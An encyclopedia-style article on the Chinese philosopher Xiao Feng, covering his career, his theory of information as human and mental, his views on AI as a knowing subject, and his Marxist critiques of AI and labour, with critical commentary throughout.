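# Xiao Feng (肖峰), Chinese philosopher of information technology: career and main works

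## Education, posts, research grants and honours

Xiao Feng (肖峰, born 1956; Xiao is the surname) is a Chinese philosopher who writes on information and specialises in the philosophy of information technology, which studies how computers, networks and AI change the way people know and act. In recent years he has written largely as a Marxist. Documents from 2022 and 2025 list him as a professor in Shanghai University's School of Marxism.

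Xiao works both on the question of what information is and on Marx's account of what machines do to workers. Xiao (2015), in *Many “-isms” about information*, a set of slides for a conference in Vienna, sorted doctrines with names such as "informationism". His Marxist work includes three articles in the Chinese journal *Marxism Studies* (马克思主义研究). Xiao (2019), in *《资本论》的机器观对理解人工智能应用的多重启示*, drew lessons about AI from the treatment of machinery in Marx's *Capital*. Xiao (2021), in *从机器悖论到智能悖论*, traced one contradiction of capitalism from the factory to the age of AI. Xiao (2022), in *数字技术资本化与劳动新异化* ("The capitalisation of digital technology and the new alienation of labour"), discussed working life online and in automated firms.

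In his 2022 article, which is fairly typical of his approach, Xiao pairs each of four kinds of digital technology with a form of alienated labour. Alienation is Marx's term for the condition in which people's own work and its products confront them as a hostile power. Livestreaming hosts hide their own feelings and perform the ones their audiences want, living on tips and platform pay while their fans generate traffic for the platform's owner. In automated production, workers volunteer for longer hours because they fear that machines will replace them. Platforms sell the data that people produce by watching videos or browsing, without paying them for it. Employers use surveillance technology to track employees from the moment they clock in, and still reach them by phone message at night. Xiao blames private ownership in all four cases and proposes a "socialist application" of the same technologies.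 His diagnosis rests on recognisable cases, but he argues for the remedy from principle and gives no example of a platform or factory where a change of owner removed the harm.

### Schools of Marxism, the state fund and author notes

A School of Marxism is a unit of a Chinese university that teaches the compulsory political courses and researches Marxist theory. In May 2024, Shanghai University's School of Marxism (2024) reported in its half-monthly bulletin, *半月志*, that it had teaching sections for Xi Jinping's political thought, modern Chinese history, the basic principles of Marxism, and morality and law. Shanghai Normal University's School of Marxism described a similar but larger structure in *马克思主义理论学位点2023年度报告*, with seven teaching sections, one department and eight research centres.

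Staff in a School of Marxism can work on subjects well beyond Marxism. Shanghai University's School of Marxism, for example, includes the university's philosophy department. The school's *半月志* for early April (Shanghai University's School of Marxism, 2025) lists new staff articles, including a study of electricity prices in Shanghai between 1883 and 1941 and a paper on Buddhist arguments against composite substances. A post in a School of Marxism is therefore weak evidence of what a philosopher writes about, and Xiao's Marxism has to be judged from his articles.

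The National Social Science Fund is China's main state fund for the humanities and social sciences. Its larger grants are called "major projects", and each has a named lead researcher. The fund's office posts lists of proposed awards for public inspection. Two of Xiao's colleagues, Zhao Ning and Zhang Lin, had projects on such a list in December 2025.

The author note in a Chinese journal article is a line giving the author's year of birth, post and university. The author normally supplies these details, and they apply to roughly the time of publication. A note is therefore good evidence that someone held, or at least used, a given title in a given year, but it does not show when the post began and rarely gives the terms of employment.

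Xiao's birth year, 1956, comes from notes of this kind in all three *Marxism Studies* articles. These are not independent sources, since the articles appeared in one journal, had the same editor, Huang Huade, and presumably took the date from Xiao himself. Still, Xiao is a fairly reliable source for his own birth year, and no document contradicts it. His birthplace and the day and month of his birth are unconfirmed.

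### A namesake who also works on AI

At least one other professor called 肖峰 works on artificial intelligence, so a search by name will return results for both. The other 肖峰 teaches at Southwestern University of Finance and Economics (西南财经大学), where he directs a research centre for AI and management science and is deputy head of the institute for big data. He studies algorithms, data mining, traffic models, financial risk and blockchain. He has published more than 70 papers in journals such as *Transportation Science*, including a 2022 paper on detecting phishing in the transaction network of the cryptocurrency Ethereum.

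Both men's names are written in Latin letters as Feng Xiao or F. Xiao, and both were active in 2022, so subject and university are more reliable than year of publication for telling them apart. The confusion matters most for honours and grants. The professor at Southwestern University, not the philosopher, holds two competitive awards from China's funds for the natural sciences, including the National Science Fund for Distinguished Young Scholars.

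### Posts from 2015 to 2025

The earliest dated post appears on the Vienna slides of 2015. The latest appears in the *半月志* for the first half of December from Shanghai University's School of Marxism (2025), which announced an article by "the school's Professor Xiao Feng". The table gives the dates of the documents, and any of the posts may have begun earlier or lasted longer.

| Date of document | Post | Document |
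|---|---|---|
| 2015 | China Youth University of Political Studies; no rank | Xiao, conference slides, Vienna |
| 2019, issue 6 | Professor and doctoral supervisor, School of Marxism of Jiangxi Normal University and China Youth University of Political Studies | Xiao, author note, *Marxism Studies* |
| 2021, issue 7 | Professor, School of Marxism of Jiangxi Normal University | Xiao, author note, *Marxism Studies* |
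| 2022, issue 5 | Professor, School of Marxism of Shanghai University; professor, Institute for Advanced Study of Philosophy and Technology (哲学与科技高等研究所), South China University of Technology | Xiao, author note, *Marxism Studies* |
| December 2025 | Professor, School of Marxism of Shanghai University | Shanghai University's School of Marxism, bulletin |

The slides give the first university's English name as "China Youth University of Political Sciences". The 2019 note gives the Chinese name, 中国青年政治学院, which is usually translated with "Political Studies" instead. The difference seems to be only in translation. Xiao is therefore listed under this university in both 2015 and 2019, though nothing documents the years between.

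By 2019 he was using two affiliations at once. The note lists Jiangxi Normal University first and gives a postal address in Nanchang, the capital of Jiangxi, which suggests that Jiangxi was his main base. The Chinese wording names both universities together before the titles "professor" and "doctoral supervisor", so it is unclear whether he supervised doctoral students at both or only one.

The 2021 note lists Jiangxi but not China Youth University. He may have left China Youth University by then, or he may have listed only one of his two affiliations. Between issue 7 of 2021 and issue 5 of 2022, Jiangxi disappears from the notes, two new universities appear, and the postal address changes from Nanchang to Shanghai. This suggests that he moved to Shanghai University during those ten months or so, but the notes show only when his listed affiliation changed, and he could have been appointed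 before the earlier article went to press.

The entry for South China University of Technology has the weakest support. The 2022 note lists Xiao as a professor at the university's institute for philosophy and technology, which confirms the title for that year, but no second document shows how long he held it. *人工智能关联的共产主义趋向探析* (Xiao and Du 2022), an article on AI and the tendency towards communism that Xiao wrote with Du Qiaoling, appeared in the university's social science journal a few months earlier. Chinese university journals publish outsiders as well as staff, so the article is only weak evidence that he held a post there.

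Xiao's affiliation with Shanghai University is better supported, because the 2022 note and the 2025 bulletin were written by different people. The bulletin gives no birth year, but there is little doubt that it refers to the same man. The school is the same, and the article it announced, in *中国青年社会科学* (a journal of youth studies), is about the alienation of intelligent technology and how it affects young people's sense of themselves as agents. The bulletin also listed articles on related subjects by two other professors at the school, Wang Tian'en on large language models and Sun Weiping on how people and machines interact.

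These documents do not establish whether each of Xiao's posts was full-time, visiting or held after retirement. He was born in 1956 and turned sixty in 2016, at the time the ordinary retirement age for men in China. Chinese universities keep some senior professors on past that age, and they also hire retired professors from elsewhere, full-time or for part of the year. Xiao gave two universities as his affiliations in 2019 and two different ones in 2022, which is consistent with any of these arrangements.

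### Three grants

Xiao acknowledges three state grants in his articles. Two are in the 2019 article. Grant 15ZDB019, a major project of the National Social Science Fund, is for research on contemporary epistemology (the theory of knowledge) based on the philosophy of information technology (基于信息技术哲学的当代认识论研究). Grant 18JZD013, a major research project of the Ministry of Education, is titled "philosophical reflection on artificial intelligence" (人工智能的哲学思考研究). In the 2021 article, Xiao acknowledges 20BZX027, a National Social Science Fund project on the philosophy of brain-computer interfaces, devices that connect the brain directly to a machine (脑机接口的哲学研究). He does not describe this project as "major". There is no grant listed in the 2022 article in *Marxism Studies*.

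The acknowledgements for all three grants use a stock formula, in which the author declares the article an interim result (阶段性成果) of the project. The formula shows that the grant existed under that number and title, and that Xiao counted the article towards it. It does not show that he led the project, even for 15ZDB019, whose title contains the name of his speciality, because ordinary team members use the same formula as the leader.

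An acknowledgement is also a poor guide to what an article contains, since an author has good reason to credit a grant widely. The 2021 article is about capitalism, data and exploitation, and brain-computer interfaces appear only in a brief warning that direct monitoring of the brain could subject people further to technology. The 2019 article, which Xiao counted towards both an epistemology project and an AI project, is mostly about steam engines, unemployment and ownership.

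It is unconfirmed whether Xiao led any of the three projects, and their funding amounts and start and end dates are also unconfirmed. Matching the grant numbers to the official award lists, which name each project's lead researcher, would settle who led them. The two National Social Science Fund grants should be in the lists of the fund's office, and 18JZD013 in those of the Ministry of Education.

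### Education, societies and honours

Xiao's place of study, subject and degrees are unconfirmed. The title "doctoral supervisor" in the 2019 note means that he is qualified to supervise doctorates, but it does not show whether he has one himself.

His posts before 2015 are also unconfirmed. He turned 59 in the year of the Vienna slides, so nearly all of an ordinary working life came before his first dated post. The slides discuss the definition of information and contain almost no political economy, which suggests that he may have worked on information technology before Marxism, although the table above could give the opposite impression. The documents cover only ten years and cannot settle which came first.

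The only documented research institute is the one at South China University of Technology. No membership or office in a learned society is confirmed. The Vienna slides carry the heading of the ISIS summit, a meeting of the International Society for Information Studies, but speakers at a society's conferences need not be members. No prize or honorary title is confirmed.

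## Writings on information and on who counts as a knower

In his writings on both information and AI, Xiao argues that there is no information and no knowledge without people. He presented this view as a definition at the Vienna conference of June 2015. By 2022 he had to defend it because machines seemed to know things.

### Four words for one Chinese term

On his slides Xiao matched a single Chinese term, 信息主义, with four English words, and much of the talk went into separating them.

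The term "informationalism" comes from sociology. In the written version of the talk, Xiao traced it to David Lyon's *The Information Society* (1988) and to Manuel Castells, who used it in the 1990s for a new kind of society built on information technology and networks. Its opposite is industrialism. Xiao pointed out that "information" here is short for recent information technology, so the word names a doctrine about computers and networks. He also called Castells a technological determinist who worshipped the technology. That is harsh, since Castells denied in *The Rise of the Network Society* that technology determines society.

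"Informatism" is mostly a term in art and poetry. It refers to art made from electronic media and data, such as census figures or search results, and in China it also names a school of internet poets that began in 1993 or 1994. Xiao also found two isolated uses outside the arts. David T. Johnson wrote of "bureaucratic informatism", in which officials hold information that the public lacks, and Rafael Capurro used "dialectical informatism" for Wolfgang Hofkirchner's attempt at a unified theory of information.

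Richard Price used the word "informationism" in 1991 for a tendency among some Scottish poets, and the word also names a trend in philosophy. Only the Chinese scholar Shen Xinxi uses the term "informatilism". Shen holds that "original information" consists of the laws, relations and structures of things in the universe, and that the information people have known since Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, derives from it.

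Xiao found some philosophical use for all four words. He settled on "informationism" as the general term because more philosophers use it, and then divided it again by what its supporters assert:

- **Axiological informationism** (axiology is the theory of value) holds that information is a more important resource than material things.
- **Epistemological informationism** holds that information guides matter. "Information" here means knowledge, ideas and purposes, so the claim is roughly that a builder's plan comes before the building.
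- **Ontological informationism** holds that information came first and produced matter. Xiao's main example is the physicist John Archibald Wheeler, who believed at different stages of his career that everything is particles, then fields, then information, and who coined the slogan "it from bit".

Xiao considered the axiological and epistemological kinds "certainly acceptable" and the ontological kind hard to accept. He barely argued for the two he accepted, and hardly needed to, because neither conflicts with materialism. Someone can value data above steel, or agree that plans guide builders, and still think that matter came before everything else.

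### The case against information as the source of matter

One of Xiao's two arguments against ontological informationism is about carriers. All the information we know of has a carrier, such as ink, air or a magnetic disk. He asked how "bare information" could exist without one and how it could have produced the first matter. He thought the doctrine was unreasonable until someone explained this. The demand is fair, although a materialist who has to explain where matter came from is not obviously better off.

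The other argument works by elimination. Ontological informationism must be a form of materialism, a form of idealism (the view that mind comes first) or a third position. Xiao ruled out materialism because information is not matter, and the third position because information cannot exist apart from matter or someone's consciousness and so is not a separate kind of being. That leaves idealism, which a materialist will reject.

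The step against the third position looks weakest. A contract cannot exist without people, or without some speech or writing to record it, yet it is neither a person nor a piece of paper. Information could likewise depend on matter and mind and still be distinct from both.

The elimination also depends on Xiao's definition of information as a mental phenomenon to do with communication and meaning. For him, "all information is 'human information'". If so, a doctrine that puts information first puts mind first, which makes it idealism almost by definition. Shannon and Warren Weaver deliberately left psychology out of their theory because they wanted a purely physical measure, which suits a science. Xiao defended his definition by arguing that philosophy studies the relation between people and the world, so its concept of information has to involve people. But philosophers who study that relation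 still need concepts for things that have nothing to do with people, and Xiao did not say why information could not be such a concept.

### Information ecology

Two years later Xiao applied the same view to the internet. In *Philosophical Dimensionality of Information ecology*, a paper for a conference in Gothenburg, Xiao (2017) treated the information around us as an environment that people can keep healthy or spoil. Others had discussed this as a matter of security, policy, economics or management, but Xiao thought it was also a philosophical one. In the abstract he gave information ecology three general attributes: it is spiritual rather than material, centred on people, and bound up with value.

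"Spiritual" probably translates 精神, which in Chinese philosophy usually means "mental" and has no religious sense. The first two attributes then follow from the Vienna definition, because if information is mental and always human, so is an environment made of it. Xiao explained the third by saying that people care about their physical and mental health, so they want a good information environment and keep trying to clean up a bad one.

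Xiao used "information pollution" to mean mainly the results of lawless behaviour online. His examples are spam, false information, "toxic and harmful information" and virus programs that people plant in networks. He wanted people to look after the information environment as they do the natural one.

False information fits his account well, because nothing is false until someone takes it as a statement about the world. Computer viruses fit badly, because a virus that wipes a hard disk does its damage by running on a machine, whether or not anyone reads the code, and this looks like a material process. "Toxic and harmful information" raises a more practical problem, since somebody has to decide what counts as toxic. An inspector can measure lead in a river, but there is no comparable test for a political rumour, and the abstract offers no criterion.

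### The contrast with Wu Kun

Wu Kun of Xi'an Jiaotong University has written on the philosophy of information since 1980. Li (2011), in *Information Philosophy in China*, suggested that Wu might be said to have founded the field in China. Li listed the same university as an affiliation and openly admired Wu, so his superlatives should be discounted somewhat. *A Reconsideration of Metatheories of Library and Information Science* also traces Chinese information philosophy to Wu's proposals in the 1980s, which supports at least the date.

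According to Li, Wu began from the traditional division of the world into matter and mind and asked what connects them. His answer was information, which he defined as the way material things and their states manifest themselves. On this definition, information exists in nature before anyone perceives it. In *Natural Logic*, which he finished writing in 1987, Wu proposed to describe nature without relying on human understanding as an intermediary. He concluded that nature has a double existence, material and informational, and evolves in both respects.

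Wu would say that the rings of a standing tree already contain information about its age, while Xiao would have to say that they are only wood until someone reads them.

Wu and Xiao differ over value in much the same way. Wu defined value by the effects things have through their interactions, and wrote of "heaven value" as well as human value. For Xiao, value enters the information environment because people care about their health.

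Wu's view fits biology better than Xiao's. Biologists routinely say that DNA carries information, and cells were copying DNA long before there were any people. Xiao could reply that this is a scientific use of the word, like Shannon's, and that philosophers need not adopt it. In that case, he and Wu may be disagreeing partly about what "information" means. It is also unclear why Wu needs a second kind of existence besides the material one if information is only the way matter shows itself.

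Xiao was unsure where to place Wu. In the Vienna talk he put him, with a "maybe", among those who treat information as a new form of materialism. In *Multiple Doctrines of Information*, a shorter abstract from the same year, Xiao (2015) put him, again with a "maybe", among those who place information beyond both materialism and idealism. Wu's definition ties information to matter, which supports the first placement, while his theory of double existence gives information a status of its own, which supports the second. In the slides, Xiao also mentions that Zhou Liqian and Søren Brier classed Wu as a "pan-informationalist", a label for thinkers who regard information as a basic property of the cosmos.

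### The 2022 article on the cognitive subject

If information needs people, it is natural to ask whether knowledge does too. Xiao (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and the New Issue of Cognitive Subject*, took up that question in the English-language journal *Frontiers of Philosophy in China*. A "cognitive subject" is simply the one who knows. In the abstract, Xiao's argument runs as follows:

1. Philosophers of knowledge have agreed that humankind is the only cognitive subject, and AI challenges that consensus.
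2. Existing AI does not have the cognitive ability that people have.
3. For existing AI, then, the question that deserves more attention is how to divide cognitive work between people and machines.
4. Values must govern this division, so that people do not hand work to a machine merely because the technology allows it.
5. The governing value is that human beings are the purpose. It sets the direction and the limits of the power that technology gives to those who know, and people can always keep the status of subject for themselves.

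Xiao did expect the meaning of humankind's position as the cognitive subject to change as AI develops from "weak" to "strong". Weak AI usually means AI for particular tasks, and strong AI usually means AI with a mind or with general abilities like a person's. His second step covers only AI as it was in 2022.

To test how much depends on that step, suppose that an AI model disproves a standard assumption in theoretical computer science, and that two specialists then simplify and strengthen the proof.

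The model would have found out something important that the specialists did not know. Whether this would refute Xiao's second step depends on what he meant by cognitive ability.

If he meant performance, the step would be false for at least that kind of work. If he meant something about how people know, such as understanding a result or caring whether it is true, the proof would not settle the question, because a proof is equally valid whether or not its producer understood it.

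Even if the second step is false, somebody still has to choose the problems, check the answers and take responsibility for them, and the principle that technology should serve human ends applies to a powerful machine at least as much as to a weak one. Xiao's principle doesn't rule out the imagined case, in which the machine makes the discovery and two people rework the proof. So if his conclusion is that people *should* keep the status of subject, it rests on the value premise alone, and better AI only makes the third step more urgent.

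But Xiao wrote that people "will always be able to" keep this status, which is a prediction about ability. A value cannot make that prediction true, and a premise about the AI of 2022 does not justify "always". He would need to show that people will always be able to follow and direct what machines discover. This is close to the claim in his Marxist work that AI cannot surpass people as a whole. The imagined case would give it mild support, since the two specialists understand the argument well enough to improve it. A correct proof that no human could follow would be much harder for his view to handle. People could still call themselves the subject, but it is hard to see what they would know except that a machine had proved something.

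A value also cannot determine who, in the imagined case, is the first to know that the assumption is false. It is the model if knowing requires only reaching a true result by a sound method, but if knowing also requires understanding the result, it may be the first person who works through the proof. Xiao would therefore need an account of understanding to defend the old consensus.

In his 2024 article *大模型的理解力之争与理解观新叙事*, Xiao described a deadlock over whether large language models understand anything. One side argues that the models cannot understand as people do because they lack a body and because of the way they work. The other points to what the models can do and to the subjective experience of understanding. Xiao proposed revising the concept of understanding by combining the humanist and functionalist views, letting the meaning of "machine understanding" grow as the technology develops,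 and moving towards an idea of understanding in which people and machines complement each other.

This position is softer than the flat denial of 2022, and it would better accommodate a proof found by a machine. It also makes it harder to argue that only people are knowing subjects, because a machine that shares in understanding arguably shares in knowing too.

Xiao was affiliated with at least two research institutes besides the one at South China University of Technology. His 2024 article lists Shanghai University's institute for the philosophy and culture of intelligence (智能哲学与文化研究院) alongside its School of Marxism, and both 2015 abstracts list the Institute of Science and Public Affairs at his university in Beijing.

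### Brain-computer interfaces

A brain-computer interface complicates any division of work between people and machines, because the machine becomes part of the person who knows. Xiao had a state grant for this subject and wrote at least three articles on it. Two appeared in 2022, in the journals *求索* and *中州学刊*, and one in 2023, in *人民论坛*. The article in *中州学刊* is titled *脑机接口技术的伦理难题与应循原则* ("Ethical problems of brain-computer interface technology and the principles to follow").

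Tan Yong cites the *求索* and *人民论坛* articles in a philosophical study of these devices, which already help disabled people. At the opening of the 2014 World Cup in Brazil, a paralysed football fan, Juliano Pinto, kicked the ball with a robotic exoskeleton that he controlled by thought, and people with the nerve disease ALS have typed by thought. Tan reports the view, probably Xiao's, that by repairing and enhancing human cognition the technology may lead to a "new evolution of the cognitive subject". Tan himself is more pessimistic and uses Hegel, Foucault and Žižek to describe three ways in which the human subject might disappear.

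On the hopeful view, people remain the knowing subject by changing what they are. It is unclear whether this is consistent with the 2022 article, where Xiao sets limits on machines for the sake of human beings. Once part of a person's thinking runs on a chip, someone has to decide whether the chip counts as part of the person or as a machine subject to those limits.

### Books

Four books appear to be Xiao's main ones. Their publishers, years and contents are unconfirmed.

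- *信息技术哲学* ("Philosophy of information technology") has the name of his speciality as its title.
- *信息主义* ("Informationism") has as its title the Chinese term that he matched with four English words in Vienna.
- *哲学视域中的技术* ("Technology from a philosophical viewpoint") seems from its title to be about technology in general.
- *技术发展的社会形成* ("The social formation of technological development") probably belongs to research on the "social shaping" of technology, the study of how social forces influence which technologies people develop.

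## Two papers on Marx, machines and artificial intelligence

In two articles in *Marxism Studies*, Xiao shifted his focus from what machines can know to how they affect the people who work alongside them. In both, he blamed the harm on private ownership rather than on the machines. He reached this conclusion in 2019 by comparing AI with the steam engine, and in 2021 by listing ways in which AI under capitalism does the opposite of what it should.

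### Artificial physical power

Marx defined labour power as the sum of the physical and mental abilities people use to make something useful. "Artificial intelligence" refers to technology that imitates and strengthens the mental abilities. Xiao proposed a matching term, "artificial physical power" (人工体能), for what engines do in place of muscle.

Others were using the term at about the same time. Hu Minzhong and Wang Manlin (2019), in *人工智能与人的智能* ("Artificial intelligence and human intelligence"), called the step from artificial physical power to AI a qualitative leap. Xiao stressed what artificial physical power and AI have in common, because he wanted to apply Marx's analysis of machinery to AI.

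He thought that people built steam engines and computers for similar reasons. Muscles are weak and tire, people cannot repeat a movement exactly, and a worker with two hands can use only so many tools at once. A steam engine removes these limits. Computers do the same for calculation and other dull information work, which people do slowly and with mistakes.

He also thought that both work in the same way. A machine builder splits a craftsman's complicated movement into simple, uniform ones and gives each to a separate tool. An engine drives the tools faster and for longer than a person could, and the factory combines the results into a finished product. A programmer likewise splits a large problem into smaller ones, and eventually into operations on zeros and ones. The computer performs these very quickly, and the program combines the partial answers.

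This is a good description of payroll software but a poor one of a neural network. The underlying arithmetic is as simple as Xiao said, but nobody splits translation into steps for a modern language model. Engineers train the model on examples, and the training adjusts billions of numbers until the output is good.

### Can an AI do only one thing?

Xiao thought that each AI program, like a machine that repeats one movement, could do only one job. One program recognised images, another translated, and another played Go. He therefore thought that a "general" or "super" AI on a single device would be hard to achieve. He considered it technically impossible for AI to surpass human intelligence as a whole, because people can coordinate everything they do and adapt to the unexpected.

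He did allow that engineers could combine devices with different functions into an "AI system", whose intelligence might become more and more comprehensive, just as a system of machines can almost match a skilled hand.

This was a fair description of AI in 2019, but even then it was a weak argument about what is possible. Xiao mentions in a footnote that Alan Turing's theoretical machine was the prototype of the computer. Turing also proved that one such machine can do the work of all the others if given the right program. Unlike a loom, a computer can therefore take on a very different task, such as translation, when someone loads different software.

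General-purpose models have since refuted the single-purpose claim. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., 2025) measured how often AI agents' work on real paid freelance projects was at least as good as a human professional's. The best agent scored 2.5% in October 2025. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 at high effort, and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

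Xiao could reply that an agent is one of his systems, since it uses other software such as a web browser. But its ability to plan and adapt comes mainly from one model rather than from a collection of specialists. If he counts it as a system anyway, his argument about single machines gives no reason to think it cannot surpass people.

Whether AI will surpass people as a whole is still open. Claude Fable 5.2 failed to meet the professional standard on more than half of the projects, and the index covers only work a freelancer can deliver by computer, which excludes nursing and plumbing. Still, a rise from 2.5% to 41.3% in about thirteen months is hard to reconcile with a limit built into the technology.

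### Old fears and the "useless class"

Xiao thought that people feared AI for the same reasons they had once feared machinery. Factory workers felt inferior to steam power, had to follow the machine's rhythm and lost their skills. People now compare their brains with computers after each famous victory by a machine, such as AlphaGo's at Go in 2016 or Deep Blue's at chess in 1997 (Xiao gives 1977). They also have to "think like a machine" to get through an automatic ticket gate.

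He concluded that people need not worry excessively about AI either, since they had eventually found that they controlled their machines and that accidents came from careless management. But long experience with engines is weak evidence about software that, unlike an engine, can follow a plan or look for a way round a rule.

Marx thought workers who smashed machines had attacked the wrong target. He wanted them to distinguish the machine from its "capitalist application", meaning its use for private profit. Xiao used this distinction to answer the Israeli historian Yuval Noah Harari, who warned in *Homo Deus* that AI might create a "useless class" of people nobody would employ.

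Xiao answered that such people would be useless only to capital. A capitalist hires workers for their surplus value, the value they add beyond their wages, and has no use for them once machines can replace them. If society owned the machines, the same people would become a "new useful class". Their work would include study, exercise, recreation and research, much as Marx imagined someone who hunts in the morning, fishes in the afternoon and writes criticism after dinner.

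This is a good reply to anyone who thinks that people without jobs are worthless. But Harari also expected the useless class to lose its political importance, and Xiao's argument is weaker on this point. Workers have been able to bargain because somebody needed their labour. If nobody needs it, they depend on whoever controls the machines, which under public ownership probably means officials. Xiao does not discuss how people who cannot threaten to strike would hold those officials to account.

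Xiao also claimed that the larger the useless class, the better for capital. Marx's labour theory of value gives a reason to doubt this, since it holds that only human labour creates new value and that machines merely pass on their own value to the product. Yu Tianyu (2025) defended the theory in *人工智能挑战背景下马克思劳动价值论时代化审思*.

Suppose a firm spends 80 on machines and materials and 20 on wages, and its workers add 40 in new value. The product is worth 120, and the surplus is 20. If the firm replaces all its workers with AI and spends the whole 100 on machines and materials, the product is worth 100 and there is no surplus.

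Yu argued that a single firm without workers would still make a profit, because capitalists share out the surplus that all workers in the economy produce. If no firm had workers, there would be no surplus to share and nobody would earn wages to buy the goods, so Yu expected capitalist production to collapse. Xiao overlooked that dismissing workers may be profitable for each firm and still ruin capital as a whole.

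Yu was also more careful about the technology. He wrote that AI cannot fully replace human labour "at least at the present stage", and then considered what would follow if it did. In his scenario, value in Marx's sense collapses, but the owners of fully automated factories could still make food, houses and yachts for one another. Displaced workers would get none of these without some claim on the output, so Xiao was right to ask who would own the wealth.

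Wang Shuixing was less worried in *人工智能的马克思劳动价值论审思* (2021). Wang taught at the same School of Marxism in Jiangxi as Xiao and quoted Xiao's 2019 article with approval. Wang called the useless class a false problem, partly because human intelligence will develop along with its tools, but he agreed that society should prepare for unemployment caused by technology.

### The machine paradox and the intelligence paradox

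Xiao uses "social paradox" to mean an outcome that contradicts what its cause should have produced. He calls what Marx saw in the factories the "machine paradox". Machinery could shorten and lighten work and increase wealth, but it brought longer hours, harder work and poverty. Xiao argues that this happens because the people who use the machines do not own them. The owner wants output, so the workers have to keep up with the machine.

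The intelligence paradox is the same reversal with AI, and in Xiao's view it spreads from the workplace into the rest of life. He described it as the machine paradox with an "information paradox" on top. Without a legal monopoly such as a patent, people will not produce enough information, but the monopoly stops many others from using it. He gave five social forms of the intelligence paradox:

| Paradox | What the technology should do | What Xiao says happens under capitalism |
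|---|---|---|
| Sharing and monopoly | Spread information, which gains value as more people use it | A few platforms keep the data that the public created |
| Intelligence and dullness | Make people cleverer | People who lose their jobs, or only press buttons, lose their mental skills |
| Lighter and heavier work | Reduce the burden of work | Time online becomes unpaid labour, and data labellers and content moderators work extremely long hours |
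| Wealth and poverty | Make most people richer | Technology giants take most of the gains, and the gap widens |
| Liberation and enslavement | Free people to supervise production and develop themselves | Employers monitor workers' attention with smart headbands, and people cannot put down their phones |

The third paradox depends heavily on the idea of digital labour, which is paid or unpaid activity that produces data from which platforms profit. If watching videos until three in the morning counts as labour, AI has made work heavier almost by definition. The claim that data labellers and content moderators are overworked in the ordinary sense does not depend on this definition, but Xiao gives no figures for their hours.

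For the fourth, he points to growing inequality in the most developed capitalist countries, again without figures. The monitoring devices he names under the fifth are plausible. But in 2019 he blamed mass surveillance on some of those countries, and he does not discuss surveillance by a socialist state in either article.

The conflict between sharing information and monopolizing it is real, but it does not look specific to capitalism, since any society has to pay for research and software somehow. China also grants legal monopolies over information, even when a machine produced it. Wang reports that in January 2020, in Tencent's suit against a Shanghai company, a district court in Shenzhen ruled that an article written by Tencent's AI was a protected work.

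Xiao's own example is the American activist Aaron Swartz, who downloaded 4.8 million academic papers and killed himself in 2013 while facing prosecution. Xiao wrongly says that Swartz put the papers on his own website for anyone to use. Prosecutors accused Swartz of intending to distribute them, but he never did.

### Three kinds of exploitation and the delivery riders

Xiao argued that machines had let capitalists take over the forces of nature, and that AI lets them take over science and data as well. He described three dimensions of the resulting exploitation.

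- **Space and time.** The internet becomes a "factory without walls", where people produce data after work as well. Firms also draw surplus value from researchers and maintenance staff far from the production line, so a factory without workers still depends on many people elsewhere.
- **Psychological.** People hand over their data gladly, because they feel that they are enjoying a free service. Algorithms also let employers calculate exactly how much more they can get out of each worker.
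- **Sensory.** People cannot see the exploitation. Someone who buys a phone seems to own the means of production, but owns only the object and not the chip designs, the algorithms or the computing power that turn data into money.

The psychological and sensory dimensions overlap, since people who enjoy a service are also unlikely to notice what it takes from them.

Xiao's best example is food delivery. A platform measures how fast its riders deliver and uses the data from all of them to raise the standard, so the harder they work, the more it demands. He names no platform or country and cites no source.

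Suppose that a hundred riders each take 40 minutes per delivery, and that the platform sets next month's limit at this month's average. If one rider cuts this to 35 minutes, the average falls by only three seconds, and that rider finishes almost five minutes within the limit. Every other rider has the same reason to hurry. Once they all take 35 minutes, the limit falls to 35, so nobody has time to spare and anyone who goes back to 40 is late.

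The riders are trapped because, under the platform's rule for setting the limit, no single rider can gain by slowing down. A private owner has an obvious motive to adopt such a rule, but public owners have done so too. Soviet planners raised the targets of factories that exceeded them, so managers learned to hold back output. Economists call this the ratchet effect.

A government can also change the rule without changing the ownership. In July 2021, the month Xiao's article appeared, China's market regulator and six other bodies told food-delivery platforms to relax delivery times and not to assess riders by the "strictest algorithm".

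### The evidence for socialist use

In one short paragraph at the end of the 2021 article, Xiao wrote that the only way out was to transform the capitalist system and put AI to socialist use. He argued that under socialism, people need not fear that machines will replace workers, because the wealth the machines create will belong to the public, and that communism needs machines to take over toil. As in his 2022 article on alienation, he gave no examples.

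China is the obvious place to look for cases, but its largest delivery and social media platforms are private companies. Yu accepted that capital still plays an important part at the present stage of socialism, but argued that the socialist system keeps capital from ruling people. If he is right, good government can remove much of the harm while private ownership continues, and Xiao's phrase "only way out" is too strong.

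In 2021 Wang offered the pandemic as evidence. He called it a worldwide "social experiment" and held that China's use of AI against the virus had shown the advantage of socialist application. But the countries he compared differed in far more than who owned their technology. New Zealand, which has a capitalist economy, also had very few infections at that time. Infection rates also do not measure working hours or who receives the profits from AI.

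A year later, Wang (2022) argued in *人工智能与马克思人的本质的“新确证”* that AI is a "new confirmation" of human nature rather than a "new alienation". He was answering Sun Weiping, who had used the second phrase in a 2020 article, not Xiao. He also quoted a passage on the benefits of information technology from Xiao's *哲学视域中的信息技术* (Science Press, 2017). Three issues later, Xiao published his own article on the "new alienation" of labour in the same journal.

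Wang reasoned that human nature consists in labour and social relations. In his view, AI takes over the dull work and leaves people the creative part, and smartphones connect them with more of the world. He agreed with Xiao that the capitalist use of technology causes alienation, but regarded this as an episode in a history of progress.

The two therefore differ mainly over emphasis, and Xiao's version is easier to test, because researchers can check whether riders have less time than they did last year. Wang held that human nature develops however technology develops, and it is hard to think of any invention, even a weapon, that would not confirm this.

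### Large models and living labour

Xiao changed part of his account after ChatGPT was released. *基于马克思对象化劳动理论的人工智能大模型探究* (Xiao, 2024) analyses large AI models using Marx's idea of objectified labour, which is past work stored in a product such as a machine. The paper's author note lists him at the School of Marxism of South China University of Technology and is a second source for his link with that university.

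Objectified labour is usually inactive until someone uses it. Xiao argued that because a large model can learn and evolve by itself, the boundary between objectified labour and "living labour", the work people are doing now, becomes blurred and movable. His position had moved considerably since 2019, when he insisted that AI was in essence still a machine.

In that article, Xiao expected people to move towards a new freedom as they work with the models. In *生成式大模型与知识异化探析*, from the same year, he warned that the models might also weaken people's ability to know things, distort what they know and deprive knowledge of its value.

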